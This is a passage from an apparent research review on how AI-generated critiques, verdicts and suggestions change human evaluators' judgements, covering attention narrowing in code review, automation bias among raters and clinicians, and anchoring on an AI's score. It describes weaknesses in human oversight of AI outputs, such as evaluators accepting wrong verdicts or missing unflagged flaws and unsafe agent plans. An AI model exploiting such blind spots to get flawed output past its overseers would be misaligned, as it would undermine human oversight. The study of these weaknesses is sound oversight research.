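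Some of the examples suggest the last of these. One honest summary describes a man who finds his co-worker dead. The unassisted labeler gave it a 7, while the assisted labeler adopted a comment that the two men work at a golf course, not a "court", and gave it a 5. There are two other printed cases in which an unassisted labeler gave an honest summary a 7, and the assisted labeler gave a 5 in both. But individual ratings were noisy. Another assisted labeler reported a "critical" error in a misleading summary and still gave it a 7.

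The rating form may also have contributed to the lower ratings. When OpenAI collected critiques to train its models, labelers had to write at least one criticism whenever they rated an answer below 7, the top score. If the experiment used the same rule, an unassisted labeler with a vague doubt had to either put it into words or give the answer a 7. A ready-made criticism would have made it easier to give the lower rating they already had in mind, which would have reflected their opinion more accurately.

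Comparing ratings of honest and misleading summaries would help show whether critiques improve evaluators' judgement or just lower ratings in general. If critiques improve judgement, ratings should fall more for the misleading summary than for the honest one by the same author. If a list of complaints just makes everything look worse, both ratings should fall by a similar amount. The comparison is imperfect because honest summaries also have real flaws, and misleading ones may already be rated too low to fall much further.

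In the ten printed examples, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.9 for honest summaries and from 3.5 to 3.2 for misleading ones, so the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7. Ten examples are too few to show anything, and choosing only cases with adopted comments probably exaggerates the fall for honest summaries. But Saunders and colleagues released the ratings for the whole experiment, so someone could calculate the gap from the full data.

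### Code reviews that start with the critic's comments

McAleese and colleagues gave the critic a more prominent role by having contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT open a form that already contained its comments. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

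Contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged or removed them, and less often edited the wording or added comments of their own. This pattern doesn't by itself show that they had stopped searching for bugs, because finding and explaining another bug is more work than deciding to remove a false comment.

Other contractors compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated whether each review covered all the serious problems and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unassisted human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time.

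People with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people without it, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing bad comments, which left their reviews with fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but still more than reviews by people without it.

If the contractors had searched as widely as they did alone and added everything CriticGPT missed, the combined reviews should have been more complete than CriticGPT's. They were not, as attention narrowing would predict. But the contractors may have had little to add, because CriticGPT alone caught far more planted bugs than they did alone. They may also have removed some correct comments, offsetting anything they added.

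OpenAI already had the materials for a better test of attention narrowing. Contractors had planted bugs in code to train and evaluate the critics, and were asked to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For many of these bugs, the researchers could have produced one critique that flagged the bug and another that didn't. They could then have randomly assigned evaluators to see one critique, the other, or neither, and measured attention narrowing for the same bug. McAleese and colleagues don't report such a test and did not release their dataset. Controlled experiments on code review have since looked at the question more directly.

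They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

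Part of the difference probably comes from real flaws that the critiques revealed, and part could come from the critiques swaying the contractors' judgment. But the critic also determined which answers the contractors reviewed. Suppose it reported problems in a quarter of the answers, including every answer that a second contractor would have rated poorly anyway. Then 24% of those answers would have been rated poorly even if nobody had read a critique. Separating these effects would have required showing the same selected answers to another group without the critiques.

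### Do more flaws lead to better judgements?

Both teams also tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, and the results were disappointing.

Before they settled on asking for lists of flaws, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped one person reach the correct answer, which they defined as the combined view of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people led to a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been chance. Labelers chose faster with help, but detecting any effect took so much labeling that the researchers abandoned the experiment.

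That standard was also poorly suited to the purpose. If a critique reveals a flaw that all five unassisted people missed, a labeler who believes the critique may choose the better answer and still be marked wrong.

McAleese and colleagues used a more reliable standard, automated tests. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

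The researchers had to generate many solutions to get one that passed, but sampled only one critique for each, and they suspected that the critic was too weak to find the bugs. If so, the contractors mostly read critiques that missed the deciding bug, which is when attention narrowing should be most harmful. But the contractors' accuracy didn't visibly fall. This is weak evidence against a very large effect, at least when people know that one of the two answers must be wrong and so have a reason to keep looking.

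### Newer forms of assistance

Researchers have since tested other kinds of help, such as pre-marked errors, lists of criteria and suggested answers. As with written critiques, people may check only the help and not the output itself.

In machine translation, evaluators often mark each error and then give an overall score. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software mark likely errors in advance. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality, and the researchers judged automation bias to be low. Some of this drop may reflect a larger number of marked errors. The researchers chose software that aims to miss few errors, even if it marks some correct text, so evaluators have fewer unflagged errors to overlook but more false ones to remove.

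Most evaluators seem to remove false critiques. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters revised an existing list of translation errors after researchers had added false ones. On average, raters removed most of the false errors, but a minority often left them in. A high average removal rate is therefore possible even if some people accept nearly everything.

Attitudes may explain some of these differences. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had filled in. Those with a more negative view of AI corrected more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more labels that were already right. More than half of the participants did not answer the attitude survey, so the groups may not be representative. Participants also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work, which fits the idea that people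 sometimes search less on purpose.

A list of criteria determines what evaluators check even more directly than a critique does. In *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of answers using a rubric written by either people or an AI model. Their accuracy fell to 61% with the AI's rubrics. One failed AI rubric put following the user's instructions ahead of safety, and content that broke the safety policy was accepted. The missing category in that rubric resembles the missing branches of the fault tree. The study shows what can happen when people follow a poor rubric, but it had only two annotators and 100 pairs. It also required the annotators to judge by the rubric, so it doesn't show how often people would choose to follow a poor one.

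Wen and colleagues suggest that critiques of critiques also shift people's attention from specific details to general principles of evaluation. They offer this as a reason their method works, but did not test it. If they are right, people could find the task easier but miss more errors of detail.

### Following the assistant when it is wrong

Google DeepMind's work on "rater assistance" gives clearer evidence about verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers assigned separate groups of raters to ten conditions. Nine showed them different parts of the assistant's output or two opposing versions of it. The researchers focused on 280 sentences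 where the assistant was least confident and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other version of the assistance significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right on about 86% of the sentences where the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence did no worse than unassisted raters on those sentences.

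A wrong verdict shown without reasons or a confidence level did not cause a significant drop. People may need some apparent support for a verdict before they follow it against their own judgement, and a critique that ends in a verdict usually provides it. Raters made only one judgement per sentence, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant made them overlook other problems.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, which included the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than no help. A labeling study with newcomers may therefore overestimate how much a critique would help experienced evaluators.

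*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern on other tasks. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions about topics such as facts, bias, deception and unsafe plans. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers with short reasons, or a version of the task that the AI had divided into smaller parts and mostly filled in.

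Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on questions that the AI model got wrong on its own, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% of the time with the suggested answers. The divided task used a different model, and on the questions that model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help made people more accurate on the questions that the models got right.

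Being able to choose a different answer did little to protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The answers were in random order, so a habit of picking the first one would not explain this. People may have found the model's preferred answer persuasive.

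These comparisons are not randomized, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Shi and colleagues also identified the model's errors from the answers it gave when working alone, and people did not always see those same answers. Still, the losses are large and similar for both kinds of help. On one set of unsafe plans for AI agents, the share that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the suggested answers and to 84.9% with the divided task. People may have missed more dangers because they accepted a wrong suggestion that the plan was safe, or because they stopped looking for dangers.

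*EduPanel* (2026) measured error detection and score changes separately. Experts checked an AI system's evaluations of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the evaluations. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't in the video and 40% of those where it missed something that was. The study had no unassisted group, so the lower rate for omissions doesn't show whether the AI narrowed the experts' attention. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. An AI evaluation may influence people less if they already have their own rating when they respond to it.

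### Where practice stands

Jain and colleagues describe how AI raters are increasingly used, while people provide data to train them and judgements to evaluate them. Biases from critiques could therefore spread through AI raters, as they can through a reward model.

Jain and colleagues also propose letting the AI rate the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. On their factual sentences, this raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people had the search results and evidence. But people then mainly review the cases where the AI is least reliable, so critiques from the same AI are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

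The published experiments provide little evidence about how critiques affect the models that developers train with these ratings. McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would be to train one model on critique-assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare the results, but they considered it too expensive. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran that test. Both also recruited their raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, so their results may not apply to contractors who label training data for a living.

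## Do reviewers search less outside the places an AI has commented on?

Reviewers probably do search less outside those places, but the two code review experiments that test this most directly don't settle it. In one, developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported fewer flaws of their own. They may have searched less, or GPT-4 may have already listed what they would have found. In the other, developers who saw an earlier reviewer's comment found other kinds of bug slightly less often than those who didn't, but the sample was too small to tell a trivial loss from a large one. A study of clinicians gives clearer evidence of a loss, though only three people worked without help in its key stage.

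### Starting from GPT-4's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, review small Java or Python programs such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers planted 48 flaws across 12 programs. Some were logic bugs, but most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code.

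Each developer was supposed to review three programs: one without help, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a review that listed every planted flaw and nothing else. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated. With either kind of help, developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. Some developers dropped out, so the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

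| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete list of planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied flaws the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Flaws the developer added (total minus kept) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Flaws in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
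| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Developers who started from a GPT-4 review listed about 50% more flaws in their final reviews than developers who worked unaided. But they added only 4.7 of those flaws themselves on average, 3 fewer than the unaided developers found.

As with OpenAI's summaries, overlap could explain this drop. GPT-4 had listed 42% of the planted flaws on average. If it also listed 42% of the 7.7 flaws an unaided developer would report, or 3.2, the developer would have 4.5 left to add. The developers added 4.7, so they may have searched as much as they would have alone.

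The complete list allows a cleaner comparison because it contained only planted flaws. Developers who received it added 5.6 others. Unaided developers reported 7.7 flaws. About 2 of these were planted, since the programs had 4 planted flaws on average and developers found about half, which leaves about 5.7 others. A correct list therefore doesn't seem to have stopped developers from reporting more flaws. But nobody rated how serious the added flaws were, so developers could have missed a serious problem and reported a trivial one instead.

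The planted flaws suggest more of a loss. Although GPT-4 had already listed 42% of them on average, the final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as the unaided reviews. If developers kept 90% of the planted flaws that GPT-4 flagged, those would account for 38 of the 50 percentage points. The other 12 would have to come from the 58% that GPT-4 missed, so developers would have found only about 21% of the unflagged flaws.

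Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain why developers with GPT-4's review found only 21% of the flaws it didn't flag. If the review had no effect on the search for those flaws, unaided developers would also have found 21% of them. To reach 50% overall, they would then have needed to find 90% of the flaws GPT-4 flagged, so GPT-4 would have helped only with flaws that developers nearly always find alone. If developers really found the same share overall with and without the review, any gain on flagged flaws must have come with a similar loss on unflagged ones.

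Developers may not have found equal shares of the planted flaws with and without GPT-4's help, however. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the program, the type of flaw and the developer's experience, showed no difference, but its 95% interval runs from half to twice the odds of finding a planted flaw. If developers found 50% without help, they could have found anywhere from 33% to 66% with it. At 66%, developers with GPT-4's review would have found about 49% of the unflagged flaws, and their attention might not have narrowed at all. The calculation is also rough because it combines a mean with a median.

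Tufano and colleagues published their data, so someone could compare how often each group found the planted flaws that GPT-4 missed. Each group should have had about 55 chances to find such a flaw. The margin of error would be nearly 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison could detect a very large drop in detection but not a modest one.

### How many of GPT-4's comments did developers keep?

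Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the flaws GPT-4 pointed out. But 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%, and they don't say how they calculated the 89%.

The researchers may have calculated a percentage for each review and then averaged the percentages. GPT-4's reviews listed anywhere from 0 to 14 flaws, so this method would give short lists as much weight as long ones. If one developer keeps 2 of 2 flaws and another keeps 9 of 14, together they keep 69% of the flaws, but their percentages average 82%. The researchers may also have included the complete lists, which developers kept almost entirely. The average of 81% and 100% is about 90%. Unless the data show otherwise, 81% is the safer estimate for GPT-4's comments.

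By either figure, developers accepted most of what GPT-4 wrote, but the comments they kept weren't necessarily important. Two other developers rated the severity of the flaws from 1 to 3, where 1 meant that the code could be approved without fixing the flaw. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other flaws that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other flaws that GPT-4 listed averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding explanatory notes, which both raters considered minor. GPT-4 also missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

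### Fewer lines together, but not fewer each

Developers commented on 484 different lines across the 24 unaided reviews, but on only 371 across the 24 that started from GPT-4's review. The lower total is not clear evidence that developers searched less of the code, because an individual review covered about as many lines in either condition. The estimated difference was 5 more lines with GPT-4's review, with a standard error of 12.

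Both results can be true if developers with the same critique comment on the same lines. Suppose two developers each comment on 40 lines. If they have 10 lines in common, they cover 70 between them. If they start from the same critique and have 25 in common, they cover only 55, although each still comments on 40. The drop from 484 to 371 therefore shows that the reviews became more alike, which is a problem mainly when a team relies on several reviewers to notice different things.

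Some of this similarity follows from the design. Everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would have overlapped more even if each person had searched the rest of the program as widely as before.

Commented lines are also a poor measure of attention, because a reviewer who reads a function carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment on it. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly focus on the places the supplied review points to. The line counts are consistent with that, but the study did not track where reviewers looked.

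### One comment from an earlier reviewer

Before AI reviewers were common, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli measured attention narrowing more directly in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020). In their online experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one short Java change containing three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers had written the comment but made it look like an earlier reviewer's. They then compared how often each group found the other two bugs.

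In one version, the comment was about a crash that would happen if the code received a missing ("null") value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect whoever calls the code to provide a valid value. In the other version, the comment was about a special case in which the code returned the wrong answer, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug the developer could find | Comment shown | No comment |
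|---|---|---|
| Null-input version: another bug of the same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null-input version: bug of a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Special-case version: another bug of the same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Special-case version: bug of a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Most reviewers who saw the comment about null inputs found the other null-input bug, while almost nobody found it without the comment. This fits the idea that confirming one flaw prepares people to look for more of the same, but not the idea that a list makes similar items harder to recall. The comment about the special case made no clear difference to whether reviewers found the matching bug, perhaps because they were already looking for such cases.

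Developers who saw a comment found the bug of a different type less often in both versions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that earlier comments are helpful reminders and that their data give no reason to hide the comments from later reviewers.

The data don't rule out a substantial loss, though. Across the two versions, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment (63%) found the bug of a different type, compared with 30 of the 42 who didn't (71%). That is a loss of about 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 28 points to a gain of about 11. The loss in the prescribing experiment was 29 points, just outside this range. The interval is approximate because pooling the versions treats two different bugs as the same. The experiment would have needed about 460 developers in each group to reliably detect a real loss of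 9 points.

They considered whether their sample was too small, and argued that the effect would still be negligible with the same proportions and ten times as many people. Their argument is reasonable for the special-case version, where the difference was 5 points. But in the null-input version, the correlation between seeing the comment and missing the other bug was about 0.18, which researchers usually call small rather than negligible. If that effect were real, developers who saw the comment would miss the other bug nearly twice as often, 33% of the time instead of 18%.

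Even so, the null-input comment would have been worth showing. Developers who saw it found an average of 1.29 of the two remaining bugs, compared with 0.94 for those who didn't. They gained far more on the matching bug than they may have lost on the other. This depends on the comment being about something reviewers usually forget, because a comment about a problem they already look for would do less to make up for any loss.

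The researchers also excluded some people who wrote no comments. In the group that saw a comment, some of those excluded may have read it and decided that nothing needed adding, which would be the most extreme form of attention narrowing. The two groups ended up almost the same size, so there is no sign that the exclusion removed many more people from one than from the other.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

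Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished, while Spadini and colleagues see no need to stop showing earlier comments to everyone. Their results differ less than their advice, because both experiments are consistent with reviewers finding moderately fewer of the flaws that the comments didn't flag. Neither experiment measured that effect precisely.

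The two studies also measured different things. Spadini and colleagues compared how often two groups found the same bug, as the definition of attention narrowing requires. Tufano and colleagues compared numbers of flaws and lines, which can change even if reviewers search just as much. For example, someone whose review already contains seven comments might notice a clumsy variable name but decide it isn't worth adding another comment. This was less likely to affect Spadini and colleagues' results because they asked developers to report as many bugs as possible and ignore design and style.

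A real difference in behaviour is also possible. One comment from a colleague obviously isn't a complete review, so it gives a developer little reason to think the rest of the code is fine. GPT-4's review typically listed nine flaws from all over the program, so a developer could reasonably assume it had covered everything. But the complete list also looked like a full review, and developers who received it still added about as many other flaws as people working alone, which doesn't fit this explanation well. That list was less than half as long as GPT-4's, so it may have left them with more energy or looked less thorough.

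Reviewers might also trust the parts an AI left without comment more, or less, than the parts a colleague left without comment. Neither experiment can show this, because neither attributed the same comment to an AI for some people and to a colleague for others. An experiment that did so would be easy to run and would show whether findings about human comments apply to AI comments.

The length of the code probably matters too. Most people will read a short change from beginning to end, wherever the comments are. In a program of 500 lines, comments can determine which parts a reviewer reads first, or at all. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers and students reviewed changes to several files. The order alone made reviewers more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If a critique leads reviewers to read certain files first,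 they may read the others less carefully, even if they eventually read everything.

### Clinicians with pre-marked notes

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied a task in which each person had many unflagged items to find. They asked 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, to mark every medical term in sections of patients' notes and link each one to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

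In the first stage, all the clinicians had to find the terms themselves. In the second, the software had already marked about three quarters of the terms for most clinicians, who could accept, change or reject each mark. The other three continued without pre-marked terms.

The terms that the software left unmarked correspond to unflagged flaws. Clinicians with pre-marked notes found a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for clinicians without pre-marking. Attention narrowing, measured on the same terms for both groups, was therefore 0.16.

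The comparison group had only three people, so one unusually careful person could have shifted its median. Comparing the clinicians with their own earlier results is more convincing. Between the two stages, those who received pre-marked notes became 12% worse on average at finding this kind of term, while the other three became 4% better. Only one clinician with pre-marked notes improved.

The loss is again not visible in the total, because clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions, while people working alone found a median of 89% of those terms. Combining these figures with the results for unmarked terms gives a total of about 89% with suggestions and 85% without. Suggestions would therefore help slightly if the goal were only to find as many terms as possible, but as Levy and colleagues point out, they would hurt if the goal were to teach the software what it had missed,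 because clinicians found fewer of those terms when they had suggestions.

The loss was greatest for terms of more than one word. Clinicians with pre-marked notes found 31% of these, compared with 64% for those without. All the unaided clinicians marked "decompensated CHF" (worsening heart failure), but only half of those with suggestions did. The software suggested only exact matches with the vocabulary, so it had probably marked only "CHF", and clinicians may have assumed the whole phrase was done. If so, a mark can lead reviewers to miss problems right beside it as well as those far away. A reviewer who sees a comment about a function's name might assume that the critic had checked the whole function.

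The clinicians didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One whose success rate had fallen from 63% to 37% reported double-checking for unmarked parts. People can also overestimate an effect. In the special-case version of the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, half the developers who were asked said the earlier comment had influenced them extremely, though it had made no clear difference to what they found. So asking evaluators whether a critique affected them is not a reliable test.

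The size of a clinician's loss had no clear relation to their performance in the first stage, so choosing the best performers would not necessarily avoid the problem.

An earlier part of the study supports the idea that people deliberately search less. When a clinician selected a term, the software suggested ten vocabulary entries, and the clinician could search for others. Clinicians searched further 82% of the time when the term was too difficult for the software to suggest a correct entry, but 73% of the time when the researchers had removed a correct entry that it would normally have suggested. In the second case, they labelled 53% of the terms correctly, compared with 76% for clinicians who still had the correct entry or had no suggestions.

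The clinicians had evidently learned where the software was reliable and searched less there, so they were most vulnerable to errors in those areas.

This task differs from reviewing an AI's output because marking terms is repetitive, the terms were not errors, and no patient was harmed if a clinician overlooked one. A reviewer looking for a serious bug may be more careful.

### Looking longer is not the same as looking harder

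Developers with a supplied review took 56 or 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those without one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that they stopped early. The longer times don't show that they searched the code at least as thoroughly, because some of the extra time went on reading and checking the supplied comments, and time spent on code is not a direct measure of how well someone examines it.

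*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some sections were labeled as AI-generated and shown with the prompt the AI had supposedly received, although people had written all the code. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the researchers could compare how people looked at identical code.

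Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 seconds longer on one six-line section that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a more complex 25-line section. Viewing times differed little for very short sections.

The researchers also measured how far people's eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest reading line by line, while long ones suggest scanning and perhaps skipping parts. The label hardly changed the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

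That conclusion treats the length of the jumps as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who read a section twice at the same pace would take longer and might well find a bug the second time, but their average jump would be unchanged. Participants may also have spent some of the time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used in their review. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

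There is some evidence that looking at code for longer could help reviewers find more bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. But people may look longer at a bug because they have already noticed it, so the correlation doesn't show that looking longer helps them find more.

The label also differs from a critique because it shows who wrote the code, not what is wrong with it. If highlighting alone can hold people's gaze, a highlighted criticism probably can too. That would not necessarily take attention away from the rest of the file. Khojah and colleagues compared how people looked at the chosen sections with and without labels, but did not report whether labels reduced the time people spent on everything else.

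Many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, and developers often make similar claims online. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from such discussions and proposes that scepticism towards AI-generated code leads to deeper and more effective reviews. The eye-tracking results suggest that some of what reviewers describe as extra depth may only be extra time. The clinicians' mistaken confidence is another reason to be cautious about how thorough people say they were.

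Unrequested AI output can also take up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials at Meta in which an AI wrote code fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes. Engineers said they felt responsible for checking the AI's fix as well as the original author's code. The slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the fixes unless reviewers clicked to see them. The trials measured time but not missed flaws, so it's unclear whether reviewers checked the fixes in addition to their normal review or in place of part of it.

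### Evidence from current tools

Much of the newer work on AI code review asks developers about their experience. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists first among the challenges that AI comments don't catch every important issue. Reviewers evidently find some of the flaws that AI tools miss. But a survey can't show how many others they overlooked, because developers can only report omissions they have noticed.

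*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of code changes written largely by AI, calls for controlled research on automation bias and fatigue among reviewers. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have recruited developers for an experiment in which they review Java code using a built-in AI assistant. Participants decide how to use the assistant, which is realistic but makes attention narrowing harder to measure, because people who ask for a critique immediately may already be less inclined to search on their own.

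The 2024 experiment used reviews from GPT-4, a far weaker model than those available in 2026. A better model leaves fewer flaws unflagged, but reviewers may miss a larger share of those flaws if, like the clinicians, they search less where they expect the model to be right. An experiment with a current model would therefore need to measure how often reviewers find the flaws the model misses.

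## How much does a critique's verdict move the overall score?

In several experiments, people who saw an AI's number before finalising their own moved about halfway towards it. Those experiments used bare numbers, such as an estimate of the share of tumour cells in an image, and much of the movement may have been a sensible use of the AI's information. There is less evidence that a verdict moves scores further than it should, especially when it comes at the end of a written critique. OpenAI's experiment on summaries can't show this because labelers saw no verdict, though their average rating still fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

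### Why a number can pull an estimate

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment on anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

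People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. An evaluator who forms a provisional score after the first few comments in a critique could likewise adjust it too little after reading the rest.

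Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. One is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and move away until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose an evaluator would consider any score from 4 to 7 fair. If the critique's verdict is 3, they move up and stop at 4, and if it is 9, they move down and stop at 7.

The other explanation is selective recall, which researchers call selective accessibility. To decide whether an answer deserves a 3, an evaluator thinks of reasons it might, and those reasons are still in mind when they choose their own score. Some evidence for this is that people take longer to produce an estimate after an implausible anchor, presumably because they could reject the anchor without recalling anything useful for the estimate.

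If evaluators adjust too little from the critique's verdict because adjusting takes effort, more time should help. Time may help less if the verdict has already skewed which evidence they recall. This selective recall could also affect what they look for, with a low verdict leading them to search for flaws and a high one for strengths.

### Two ways to measure the pull

When the evaluator gives a score before seeing the verdict, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

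> Weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (verdict − first score)

If the first score is 6, the verdict is 3 and the final score is 4.5, the weight is (4.5 − 6)/(3 − 6), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the evaluator kept their first score, and 1 means they adopted the verdict. An evaluator who moves away from the verdict, raising the score from 6 to 7, has a weight of about −0.33.

The measure becomes unstable when the first score is close to the verdict, and is undefined when the two are equal. Averages can also mislead. If half the evaluators ignore the verdict and half copy it, the average weight is 0.5 even though nobody combined the verdict with their own first score.

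If the critique comes first, there is no first score to compare with. The experimenter can instead randomize the verdict and calculate an anchoring index, a measure that comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*:

> Anchoring index = (mean score with high verdict − mean score with low verdict) / (high verdict − low verdict)

Suppose two groups read the same answer and the same comments, but one sees a verdict of 6 and the other a verdict of 3. If their mean scores are 5.2 and 4.0, the index is the 1.2-point difference in scores divided by the 3-point difference in verdicts, or 0.4. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune, using medians, gives 20/55, or about 0.36.

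Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. This makes results comparable across questions, because an anchor of 3 is extreme for an answer most people would rate 8 but not for one most would rate 4.

Studies of critiques would also benefit from a third group that reads the comments without a verdict. If this group's mean score in the example were 5.0, the high verdict would have raised scores by 0.2 out of a possible 1 point, and the low verdict would have lowered them by 1.0 out of a possible 2. The index of 0.4 would not show that the low verdict had a much larger effect. A fourth group that sees no critique would show how much the comments alone had lowered the score.

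### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with marks on the cells it had detected and examples meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

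The researchers used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance between their final estimate and the AI's. The mean was 0.51, which looks like moving halfway to the AI's estimate.

However, this version counts movement in any direction. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist ignores it. Two weeks later, their estimate might drift to 35% or 45% by chance. The ordinary weight would be −0.25 or 0.25, which averages to zero, but this version gives 0.17 or 0.25. When the AI's estimate is almost the same as the person's first one, any drift much larger than the gap gives a value close to 0.5. Some of the 0.51 could therefore come from chance drift.

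The researchers also used a regression to estimate how strongly the final estimate depended on the pathologist's own first estimate and on the AI's:

| | Own first estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

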